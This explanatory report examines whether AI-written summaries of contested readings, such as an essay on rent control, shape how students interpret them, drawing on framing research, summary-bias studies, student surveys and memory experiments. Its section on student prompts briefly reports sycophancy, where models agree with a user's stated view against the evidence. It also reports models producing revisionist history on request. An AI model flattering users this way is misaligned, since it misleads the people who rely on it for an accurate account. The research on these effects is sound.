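# Does AI-supplied framing of readings reduce students' capacity to form their own opinions about contested material?

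## What does it mean for an AI to frame a reading?

Students often read a chatbot's summary of an assigned text before they open the text itself, and some never open it. The summary gives them a first idea of what the text is about and how to judge it. This framing matters most with contested material, meaning readings on questions where informed people disagree over values, evidence or interpretation.

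Suppose a politics student is assigned a twenty-page essay in favour of rent control, the policy of capping what landlords may charge. The author argues that caps let people stay in neighbourhoods where they have built their lives, that a home is unlike other goods, and that tenants bargain from a weak position. She also concedes, over four pages, that some landlords respond to caps by selling their properties, which leaves fewer homes to rent. The student pastes the essay into a chatbot, asks for the key points and gets five bullet points. Three concern the supply of rental housing, one mentions neighbourhoods and one mentions bargaining power. All five are accurate, but when the student then opens the essay, he reads it as a piece about housing supply with some remarks on community.

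AI-supplied framing is the frame a student receives, along with the facts, from an AI summary, explanation or answer that they read before the text or instead of it.

### Selection and salience

Communication scholars had used the word "framing" loosely for years before Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave it a definition that others still use. By his definition, a writer frames a subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience) than the rest, so that the text promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. A writer can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

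Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A text need not do all four. The chatbot's bullets on rent control do roughly the first two, presenting a shortage of homes as the problem and the effect of caps on landlords as the cause. The bullets don't recommend anything, but a student who sees the problem as a shortage will find some remedies natural, such as building more homes, and others irrelevant.

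Omissions can guide readers as much as the text itself, since readers who have only one interpretation have nothing to compare it with. This is especially true of summaries, which leave out most of the original. A 150-word summary of an 8,000-word essay omits 98% of it. Whoever writes the summary, whether an AI, a teacher or a classmate, frames the essay by choosing what to keep. Framing is therefore not a fault in itself, and an AI's framing should be judged by its effect on readers.

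The framing may not influence the student. Entman stresses that salience depends on the reader as well as the text, and that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. A student who grew up in a rent-controlled flat might focus on the single bullet about neighbourhoods and barely notice the other four.

Researchers distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). Equivalence framing words the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as saying that two-thirds of voters support a policy or that one-third oppose it. In the best-known demonstration, retold by Entman, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected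 outcome, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it.

Emphasis framing means stressing some considerations over others. Someone writing about homelessness can focus on children's right to a safe home or on the cost of emergency shelters, and the two versions make different points. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

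The difference affects how we should interpret a change of mind. People who switch programmes because "saved" became "die" have learned nothing new about the disease (though Brugman notes that a speaker's choice of wording can itself hint at which side the speaker is on). But hearing about public health gives people a reason to support mandatory testing, and they may be right to give it weight. AI summaries of essays frame mainly through emphasis, and also through wording. Most of the frames that researchers have tested also rely on emphasis. In an earlier review of experiments on political framing, Brugman and a colleague counted about nine emphasis frames for every equivalence frame.

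### What a language model does when it summarises

When the student presses enter, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the student's request and the essay as one long string of text. It processes this string as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the string. The model then computes the probabilities again, and the process repeats until the summary ends. Many current chatbots also generate working notes this way before they answer.

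The probabilities depend on everything in the string and on the model's training. Training starts with predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Housing supply got three of the five bullets because they were a likely continuation given the essay, the request and this training, not because anyone judged that the topic deserved that much space. A request for "the author's main moral argument" would have produced a different list. If the student had typed only the essay's title, the model might not have had the essay's text, and would then have based its summary on related text from its training data or a web search.

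The student therefore supplies part of the frame, sometimes knowingly. For *The AI Reading Conundrum and Its Implications for Pedagogy*, Eaton (2024) interviewed 35 of his former writing students at the University of Toronto. One, whom he calls Alya, liked that an AI tool fitted its summary to whatever she wanted from a source, and she sometimes did not look at the source at all. Adil said he started with a summary of a long document and then asked the chatbot questions. Ria always went back to the original before using it in a paper, which Eaton found only a minority did. These habits expose students to a frame to different degrees. When Alya skips the source, she has only the frame, while Adil builds his questions on it and Ria can check it against the text.

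A classroom pilot gives some idea of what a frame can look like once a student has absorbed it. *Automated Aid or Offloading Close Reading* describes how Watkins had first-year students at the University of Mississippi use AI reading assistants on an essay by the media critic Neil Postman in spring 2023. Postman retells a legend in which a king warns that writing will give people only the appearance of wisdom, and he argues for counting what a technology takes away as well as what it brings. One student reported that the AI made it easier to recognise "the theme of technology changing the world around us". This describes Postman's topic but omits his argument, though the AI may not have caused the omission. Other students benefited, including one with learning disabilities who could now follow the main claims of each section.

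### An opinion of one's own

If every summary frames its subject, and every reader brings frames from home, school and the news, then nobody's opinions are uninfluenced, and having an opinion of one's own must mean something else. Entman describes the same difficulty with public opinion. When differently framed poll questions get different answers, there is no obvious way to tell which answer is the real one, because people would first have to agree on which frame was the fairest and most complete.

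On a more workable account, a student has his own opinion on a disputed question if he can give reasons for it, knows the main rival view, and could revise his opinion on new evidence. If he opposes caps in the rent control case, he should be able to say why the loss of rental homes outweighs a tenant's claim to stay, and to state the author's case in terms she would accept. He should also be able to name something that would change his mind, such as a city where the supply of homes did not fall after it capped rents.

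On this account, it does not matter whether the student agrees with the chatbot. He can come to hold the view its summary suggested for good reasons of his own, or reject it out of contrariness without any reasons. It also does not matter if he borrowed some of his reasons, although philosophers disagree about how much a person can take on trust from others before the thinking stops being his.

The standard is demanding, and many adults who have never used a chatbot would fail it on most political questions. Entman similarly observes that readers can recall their own facts and supply explanations that a text leaves out, as professors routinely encourage students to do, but that on most social and political matters people are not that well informed or mentally active. Evidence that students who use AI fall short therefore needs to be compared with how the same students would have done if they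 had read the text unaided, skimmed it, or skipped it.

### Three outcomes that need separate evidence

People who worry about AI framing may have any of three changes in mind.

- **Opinion shift** is a change in what a reader thinks about an issue after meeting a frame. Researchers usually measure it with a rating, for instance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They take it before and after the reading, or compare groups that saw different summaries.
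- **Convergence** is a narrowing of the range of views or interpretations across a group. To measure it, researchers compare the spread of ratings, or count how many different main arguments students find in the same text. One student alone cannot show it.
- **Capacity loss** is a lasting fall in the ability to interpret, weigh and defend a view without the AI. Measuring it takes a new text, no chatbot and a delay of weeks or months. Graders who do not know which students used AI would score their reasons, their account of the rival view and their response to new evidence.

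Any of these can happen without the other two. For example, four students might rate their support for rent control at 2, 3, 5 and 6, then read an AI summary that favours caps and answer 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each student's opinion has shifted up a point, but they disagree with one another as much as before, and if each can still argue the case, their capacity to form their own opinions is unchanged.

Now suppose the ratings stay at 2, 3, 5 and 6, but all four students tell their teacher that the author's main argument concerns housing supply. Reading unaided, one would have said supply, one fairness, one community and one bargaining power. Their interpretations have converged, although their opinions of rent control haven't changed. Or suppose their ratings and interpretations stay as varied as ever, but next term, when they read an essay on drug policy without a chatbot, none of them can set out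 the opposing case, which all four could have done in September. They have lost capacity in a way that an opinion poll wouldn't detect.

Averages can mislead here too. If the four ratings went from 2, 3, 5 and 6 to 4, 4, 4 and 4, the average would still be 4. A study that reported only averages would show no effect, even though every student had changed position and their disagreement had disappeared.

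The three outcomes also differ in how bad they are. Teachers assign contested readings partly hoping students will change their minds, so an opinion shift may be a sign that the reading worked. Convergence could come from a shared error or from students noticing the same strong argument. Capacity loss is harder to defend, and it also takes the most time and money to test for.

### How researchers test for an effect

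Surveys can show how many students use AI on their readings, but they are a poor guide to how it affects them, because students who use AI differ from those who don't. *Reading at university in the time of GenAI* (Corbin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 philosophy students at three Australian universities. Among the 20 who spoke a language other than English at home, 90% had used AI on their readings, compared with about 46% of the English speakers. If AI users were found to write weaker essays, the cause might be the AI or the difficulty of reading philosophy in a second language.

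Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide which students get the AI summary and which get the plain text, or which of several summaries each student gets. On average, the groups are then similar in language, ability and prior opinions, so if they end up further apart than chance would easily explain, the summary is the likely cause.

Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before collecting data, the researchers file a public, dated record of what they predict, how many people they will test and how they will analyse the results. Without this record, a researcher could measure opinions on twenty issues and write up only the one that moved. At the usual statistical threshold, a test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. If the summary had no effect on any of the twenty issues, and the tests were independent, the chance of at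 least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Effect size gives the magnitude of a difference. The common measure is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose students who read a summary favouring caps average 4.6 on the seven-point scale, students who read a summary against caps average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If scores are bell-shaped, the average student in the first group would score higher than about 66% of the second. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If summaries make opinions converge, the standard deviation falls, so d can rise even when the averages move no further apart. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the same gap of 0.6 points would give d = 0.6.

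### How many students read this way

The answer depends a good deal on whether the survey asks about ever or often, and about readings or about coursework in general.

The newest figures come from *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), a September 2026 survey of 1,003 US college students, weighted to represent the country. *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that 39% said they use AI to summarise readings, while 60% said their peers do. Students may be hiding their own use, overestimating other people's, or thinking of the worst case they have seen when asked about peers. The gap nearly disappears for a more respectable use, with 61% saying they have AI explain difficult concepts and 58% saying their peers do. This suggests that 39% is more likely to be too low than too high. The sample is limited for this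 report's purposes because only 4% of it studied arts and humanities, where much of the contested reading is.

British figures are somewhat higher. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates. For assessed work, 49% had at some point used AI to summarise a relevant article and 61% to explain concepts. When asked how they combine AI with traditional sources such as textbooks and lecture notes, 29% said they used the two equally and another 29% said they used both but AI more. The 8% who mostly used AI and rarely used traditional sources are the most likely to see the AI's framing instead of the text.

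Students who have used AI to summarise a reading do not necessarily do so often. St. Olaf College's *Generative AI Use & Perceptions Frequencies & Means* (2026) covers students at a small American college in spring 2026. Of the 378 AI users who answered the question, 14% often or very often had AI summarise class readings, materials or notes, and 35% never did. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* reports that 68% of students at that much larger institution used AI to summarise information, and 71% of those used it on assigned readings and study materials. That is roughly half of respondents, although volunteer instructors handed out the survey and 40% of respondents came from the business school.

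Figures for school pupils are vaguer because they cover homework in general, which includes far more than reading. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that the share of American middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

The philosophy survey is the closest fit for contested material. Corbin and colleagues found that 54.5% of respondents had used AI on course readings, and about 20% did so frequently or very frequently. Most thought the readings were important. Two-thirds blamed lack of time for not completing them, and one-third found them too complicated. Only 101 of the 800 to 1,000 students invited responded, so the sample is small and self-selected, and these students were using the weaker models of 2024.

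Only 13.9% of them agreed with the statement "I trust GenAI", and 9.9% agreed that they rely on it. The trust statement is about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether students trust AI's interpretations of a text. Distrust may also lead students to check a summary for errors rather than framing. The student with the rent control essay could have checked all five of his bullets against the original and found nothing wrong with any of them.

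## How does a slant get into an AI summary?

An accurate summary can still be slanted by which facts the model keeps, where it puts them and what it calls them, and sometimes by what the student typed. Yale researchers who tested AI-written history on readers distinguish between latent and prompted bias. Latent bias comes from the model's training without anyone asking for it, while prompted bias appears because a user or developer told the model to take a side.

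### Three accurate summaries of one paragraph

Suppose a reading on rent control contains this paragraph:

> Rent caps help the tenants who already have them. These tenants pay less, move less often and can keep their children at the same school. But some landlords respond by selling, and in a few cities this may have left fewer homes to rent and pushed up rents in uncapped buildings. Economists disagree about how large the effect is. A city considering caps has to weigh the interests of the people who live there now against those of people who would like to move in.

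A chatbot might keep only the middle of it:

> Some landlords respond to rent caps by selling, and in a few cities this may have left fewer homes to rent and pushed up rents in uncapped buildings. Economists disagree about how large the effect is.

Nothing in the summary is false, but a reader would not learn that anyone gains from caps, and would think that experts disagree only about how much harm caps do. The summary also leaves out the choice between present and future residents, which is the part no economist can settle.

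Or the chatbot might keep every point and change only the order:

> Some landlords respond to rent caps by selling, and in a few cities this may have left fewer homes to rent and pushed up rents in uncapped buildings. Economists disagree about how large the effect is. Tenants whose rent is already capped pay less, move less often and can keep their children at the same school. A city has to weigh the people who live there now against those who would like to move in.

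The summary presents caps as the cause of a problem, whereas in the original they help tenants before running into one. This makes the tenants' gains read like a consolation, and someone who skims the summary's first two sentences will miss the tenants altogether.

It could also keep the points and their order but change the words:

> Rent caps protect sitting tenants, who avoid steeper bills, upheaval and a change of school for their children. Some landlords cash in by selling, which in a few cities may have left fewer homes to rent and raised rents in uncapped buildings. Economists disagree about the size of these effects. A city has to weigh its own residents against newcomers.

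"Protect", "upheaval" and "cash in" all lean towards the tenant, and "its own residents" implies that the people already there have a prior claim. The reader doesn't learn that the author took no side. Grammar can also create a slant. For example, "homes leave the rental market" leaves out the landlords who decided to withdraw them. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) tests whether models can spot and undo much the same kinds of edits in news stories, including changes to evaluative words, who appears as the one acting, and what gets prominence.

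### What the model works from, and what it drops

Without the author's text, a model must rely on its training data or a web search, which cover some subjects far better than others. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) asked five small and medium-sized models about 500 contested historical events without giving them a text. For each event, the researchers wrote two short accounts, one based on mainstream scholarship and the other on a revisionist version promoted by a government or movement. Three other models then judged which account each answer was closer to. Under neutral prompts, the share of answers not judged closer to the mainstream account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

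Few of those answers endorsed the revisionist version outright. The most common fault was to soften or leave out the worst of what happened, for example by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini more often presented the two versions as equally valid. Answers written as museum labels, speeches or social media posts were worse than those written as fact-checks or textbook passages.

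The failure rate was 5% or less for events in North America and most of Western Europe, 22.7% for the United Kingdom and over 35% for Croatia, Estonia, Guinea and Iran. Ortu and colleagues suspect that sparse English-language documentation is one reason, but they did not test this. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, so the figures for many of the others are based on very few events (only one for Iran).

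A summary may not reflect all of the text the model was given. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's position from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. The reconstruction failed where a summary had left out a speaker or garbled their position.

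Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of the speakers in the middle of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers, and speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least. The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly because they omitted more of the other parties' arguments. Misreporting accounted for much less of the difference. Speakers of languages other than English were also represented less well, even when the model worked from official English translations.

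Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order problem. Having it summarise each speech separately and then merge the summaries by theme did help, but the gaps between parties and languages remained.

These debates are closer to contested readings than most test material is, because they present rival positions side by side, like a textbook chapter on five theories of justice. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a related loss in AI summaries of public consultations, which tended to under-represent minority positions. Choosing what to include can also exaggerate a point. For example, the chatbot's five bullets on the rent control essay gave too much weight to the author's concession about landlords.

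### Tone and order in 2,000 reviews and interviews

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tried to count how often summaries change a text's tone or dwell on its opening. They had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR.

For the framing-change score, another model (GPT-4o-mini) classed each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral:

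framing-change score = summaries whose class differs from the source's / all summaries

For the primacy score, the researchers split each source into thirds. They used software to represent the meaning of the summary and of each third as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the summary's list was to each of the others. A summary counted as biased if its similarity score for the opening third was more than 0.05 higher than for the middle third.

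| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The averages are 21.86% for framing change and 5.94% for primacy. Without Phi-3-mini, a very small model, the framing average is about 19%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of neutral, rather than between positive and negative. Positive reviews tended to become neutral, while interviews moved between negative and neutral in both directions.

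Some of the measured change must be noise, so I would not read 21.86% as the share of summaries that mislead. GPT-4o-mini's classifications matched reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If the other 8% were errors, and errors on source and summary were independent, about 15% of faithful summaries would seem to change class, which is roughly the score of the better models on reviews. The real noise is probably lower, since a review that is hard to classify will often have a summary that is hard to classify in the same way.

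Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing. A summary that covers only housing supply and one that covers only tenants could both count as neutral. The measure can also penalise a fair summary. In one published example, a review opens with praise for a tablet and ends with the reviewer returning it. The summary mentions the praise, the faults and the return, but the classifier recorded a change from neutral to negative. Based on earlier psychology research, Alessa and colleagues assumed that such changes affect readers, but they did not test any readers.

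They also tried 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries. For Llama 3 on reviews, making negative words less likely as the model wrote reduced framing change the most, from 14.5% to 13.6%, but it raised the primacy score from 7.0% to 18.4%. On interviews, a prompt telling the same model to be unbiased and cover the whole text cut framing change from 21.9% to 21.0%, but primacy again rose steeply. Several methods helped Phi-3-mini more, cutting its framing score on reviews from 34.5% to about 23%.

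Summarising each third of the source separately, with an equal word allowance, made summaries resemble the whole source more closely, but they resembled the opening most. Across 90 combinations of method, model and data, the primacy score fell only once, from 5.4% to 4.2%, when Phi-3-mini summarised reviews using a method that keeps the unpredictability of the model's word choice steady.

The other three remedies concerned invented facts. Alessa and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 57.33% when the models judged news from after their training ended. Requiring a confidence level with each verdict helped the two smallest models but did little for Llama 3.

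All four models were small or old even in 2025. Tests on newer models measure other things, mainly word choice, certainty and political lean.

### The author's words and the author's doubts

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing more directly than a sentiment score can. They took one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems and had three models judge whether each imposed an interpretation on the event, then corrected the totals using 320 summaries that experts had labelled. One human-written summary reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" and mentioned neither the study nor the donkey meat.

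Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 often framed a higher share of their summaries than the human writers did. The gap was clearest in political news, where the humans already framed about 53% of theirs. These models are also old, and a one-sentence summary has to leave out more than a summary with five bullet points.

Hedges, the words that mark a claim as uncertain, are easy to lose in rewording. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single-sentence scientific findings as news. Claude Opus 4.7 changed how certain the finding sounded in 55.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. Journalists writing about the same findings did so in 23.9% of cases, though their task was not quite the same.

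Claude and Gemini mostly made findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 weakened them about twice as often as it strengthened them. When five cheaper models worked on whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims, increasing it at least three times as often as they decreased it. An AI judge did the scoring, and its scores matched the average of 129 human raters better than a typical rater's did. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so many of these shifts must be slight.

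AI summaries may lose spoken expressions of doubt more easily than written ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that in summaries of Japanese medical videos, conversational hedges decreased by more than formal hedges increased. This could matter to a student who uses AI to summarise a recorded lecture or a podcast.

A summary can also stretch a finding beyond the people or places it came from. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and abstracts. One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 turned this into "an effective and safe treatment option". On medical abstracts,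 ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

The researchers also had human experts' summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. The measure is strict, since it counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" as broadening, which many teachers would accept.

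Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Narrower instructions worked better for Belem and colleagues. When they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, changes in news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the remaining errors were split about equally between both directions.

In *Generics in science communication*, a follow-up study, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and chatbots how best to report a single, statistically significant finding about a treatment. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the flat "is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the flat version in 52% of its runs, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the humans'. The task was to choose a phrase, not to write a summary, but the wording matters for students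 because laypeople, most of whom had been to university, took flat claims to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

All this evidence on certainty and scope comes from science and medicine. Removing qualifiers would be at least as harmful in a contested reading, where the dispute is often about scope. If a summary of the rent control paragraph dropped "may have" and "in a few cities", it would turn a disputed finding into a general rule that rent caps reduce the supply of homes.

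### What the student asks for

A prompt can easily slant an AI summary. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning summaries of 1,000 news articles, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the results. It classed 88.8% of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries as left and 60.5% of its right-leaning ones as right. For Grok 4, the figures were 95.3% and 83.4%. Small open models mostly failed to produce the requested slant, and their failed attempts were classed as centrist. Because Gemini was the only judge, it is hard to know whether the models write less convincingly for the right or Gemini is less likely to recognise a right-leaning slant.

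Kennedy and colleagues also describe a general drift to the political centre, which they think may come from safety training. Their evidence on faithful summaries is weak, because the best of the nine models matched the articles' political labels only 48% of the time when it read the articles themselves. At best, 44.2% of the faithful summaries matched the label of the original article.

If the drift is real, it is a bias that few students would think to look for. AI companies test their chatbots for political even-handedness, which is reasonable for a chatbot's own answers. But even-handedness distorts a summary of one author's case, because it makes someone who argued hard for rent control seem to see both sides.

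Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even against the evidence. Unlike prompted bias, it arises when the student hasn't asked for a side but has revealed his own view, for instance by typing "I've always thought rent control was a disaster, what does she say?" Ortu and colleagues cite earlier research that finds this tendency across models trained on human ratings, presumably because people rate agreement highly.

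Their own test applied much blunter pressure by rewriting the history prompts to ask outright for the revisionist version, for example as a post defending a country against "false accusations". The share of answers that did not side with the scholarship rose from 11.5% to 80.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 31.6% to 96.9% for Mistral-7B. No historians helped to write the reference accounts, but a jump that large does not depend on fine judgements about them. The test shows that the models followed explicit requests, but it does not show how far a passing remark would have moved them.

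Students sometimes need an AI to follow a one-sided request. A student preparing for a class debate may want the best case for a view he rejects, and he knows that he is getting one side. Another might type "explain why rent control fails" because he assumes that it does. He could get much the same text and mistake it for a summary of the evidence.

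## Why might a frame that comes first limit a reader's own interpretation?

Psychologists have described several processes that could explain how a slanted summary might still influence a student who then reads the whole essay. They discovered most of these processes long before chatbots existed and rarely tested them on contested readings, so the implications for the student with the rent control essay are partly guesses, some much more worrying than others.

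### Anchoring and primacy

Anchoring is the tendency of the first information a person receives to influence their later judgements. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it in front of people, and asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen, adjust it until it seems plausible, and so tend to stop too soon.

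Primacy is the related tendency for early items in a series to count for more than later ones. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of a stranger's traits that began with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ended with "stubborn" and "envious". Others heard the list in reverse order and formed a worse impression. Asch argued that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones, so that "critical" might suggest good judgement in an intelligent man and spite in an envious one. The essay's sentence about a tenant who has kept the same flat for thirty years could be affected in a similar way. A reader who has just seen three bullets on housing supply may take it to be about a flat that nobody else can rent, while a reader who has just seen a bullet on neighbourhoods may take it to be about someone who belongs there.

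Because of these effects, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compares summaries at the top of a results page with summaries in the middle. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of order in online shopping. They showed 278 American adults the descriptions of four Amazon products, followed by an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. Participants rated the product after each step. The AI summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

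This is fairly good news for students who go on to read the text, since the original source could replace the summary as their anchor, but it doesn't help those who stop at the summary. The products also included dog leashes and bin bags, which few people have strong feelings about. In contrast, a student whose parents are landlords probably formed views on renting long before reading the chatbot's summary.

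### Reading as a burglar or a home buyer

A frame can also guide what readers look for. In *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, Pichert and Anderson (1976) gave 56 University of Illinois students a story about two boys who skip school and wander round the large house where one of them lives. Some details would interest a burglar, such as a coin collection and a side door that is always open. Others would interest a home buyer, such as a damp basement and a leaking roof. Some students read the story as a burglar, some as a home buyer, and the rest without a role.

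After a 12-minute vocabulary test, the students wrote down all they could remember. The "burglars" recalled 69% of the details that mattered mainly to a burglar, while the "home buyers" recalled 49%. Of the details that mattered mainly to a home buyer, the "home buyers" recalled 51% and the "burglars" 36%.

Pichert and Anderson explained this with schemas, which are mental outlines of familiar kinds of things or events, with slots for the parts a person expects. A burglary schema has a slot for loot, which the coin collection fills, but no slot for a leaking roof. They could not tell whether details without a slot did not stay in memory or readers paid them less attention.

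In a follow-up study, *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (Anderson and Pichert, 1977), 39 students recalled the same story twice, and half were asked to switch roles before the second attempt. Those who switched recalled an extra 7.1% of the details that mattered to their new role, whereas those who kept their role recalled 2.9% less of the details that didn't matter to it. In a repeat with 16 students, all of whom switched, the gain was 10%. One student who switched to the home buyer role remembered the damp basement while mentally checking the house for faults. The students had therefore stored some details that they didn't recall in their first role.

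That suggests an easy remedy would be to ask the student to think about the essay again as a tenant, but this may have to happen soon after the reading. *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text* (Keenan, 1986) repeated the experiment with three stories and found that switching perspectives worked immediately but not after a week, when people still recalled more of what had suited the perspective they read from. A student who reads the essay as being about housing supply on Monday might therefore respond well to a classmate's point about community on Tuesday, but have little to add by the following week.

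These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a chatbot's summary, because the researchers told students to keep a role in mind and a summary comes with no such instruction. Even with the instruction, the home buyer role only weakly affected what students recalled. Their recall depended less on an idea's importance to a buyer than on its importance to readers without a role. Pichert and Anderson suspected that this was because students knew less about buying houses than about burglars, who were familiar from novels and television.

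### A headline and the article under it

News headlines are closer to the student's situation, because they precede a text without assigning the reader a role. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave students articles whose headlines emphasised either the main point or a secondary one. *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (Konnikova, 2014) describes one of these articles, which reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year after falling 10% over a decade. Half the readers saw the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate" and half saw "Number of burglaries going up", both of which were accurate.

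According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students averaged 58% on a surprise quiz about factual articles when the headline matched the main point and 46% when it didn't. But the misleading headline did not affect their conclusions, since they predicted that burglaries would fall the following year whichever headline they had seen.

Opinion pieces produced the reverse pattern. One contrasted a member of the public's worries about genetically modified food with a scientist's view, under a headline taken from one side or the other. The headline didn't affect what students remembered, but those who read in it that such foods "may pose long-term health risks" predicted much higher future health costs than the article's evidence justified. Konnikova's explanation is that readers notice and correct for a blatant mismatch between headline and article but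 miss a subtle one. Ecker and colleagues add that a headline steers readers towards one interpretation as they read, and they find it hard to update their memory afterwards.

If the same holds for AI summaries, a student could do well on a comprehension quiz about the rent control essay and still overestimate how many homes his own city would lose if it capped rents. A teacher who tested only recall would miss the effect. However, the sample was small, and the food article involved a dispute between a layperson and an expert, which is easier to judge than one between two sets of values.

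### Leaving the work to the tool

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. In the best-known experiments, by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. People who expected later access were better at remembering where to find the information. A further claim, that hard questions make people think of computers, has held up less well, as the title of *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* suggests.

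Trivia is a poor stand-in for interpretation, and forgetting what a computer has stored is often sensible. But a student who lets a chatbot identify an author's premises, concessions and conclusion misses the practice of identifying them himself, even if he can reopen the chatbot's list later. Missing that practice once hardly matters, but if he misses it with forty readings a year, he may never get good at it.

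Offloading may also encourage more offloading. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to do simple tasks with or without AI. Those who used it became worse at judging how much time it saved and afterwards chose it more often. In the paper's other comparisons, people overestimated the savings to begin with.

### Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own

In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some people look up explanations of everyday things online, then asked everyone how well they could explain unrelated topics. Across nine experiments, searching raised people's estimates of their own knowledge because they mistook access to information for understanding it.

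Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched for explanations felt more able to explain things than people who read the same explanations without searching. In their last experiment, participants who did not search but saw a list of results with short previews before reading became as confident as the searchers, presumably because the previews made the explanations feel familiar. An AI summary is a longer preview, so an essay may feel familiar to students before they have thought about it.

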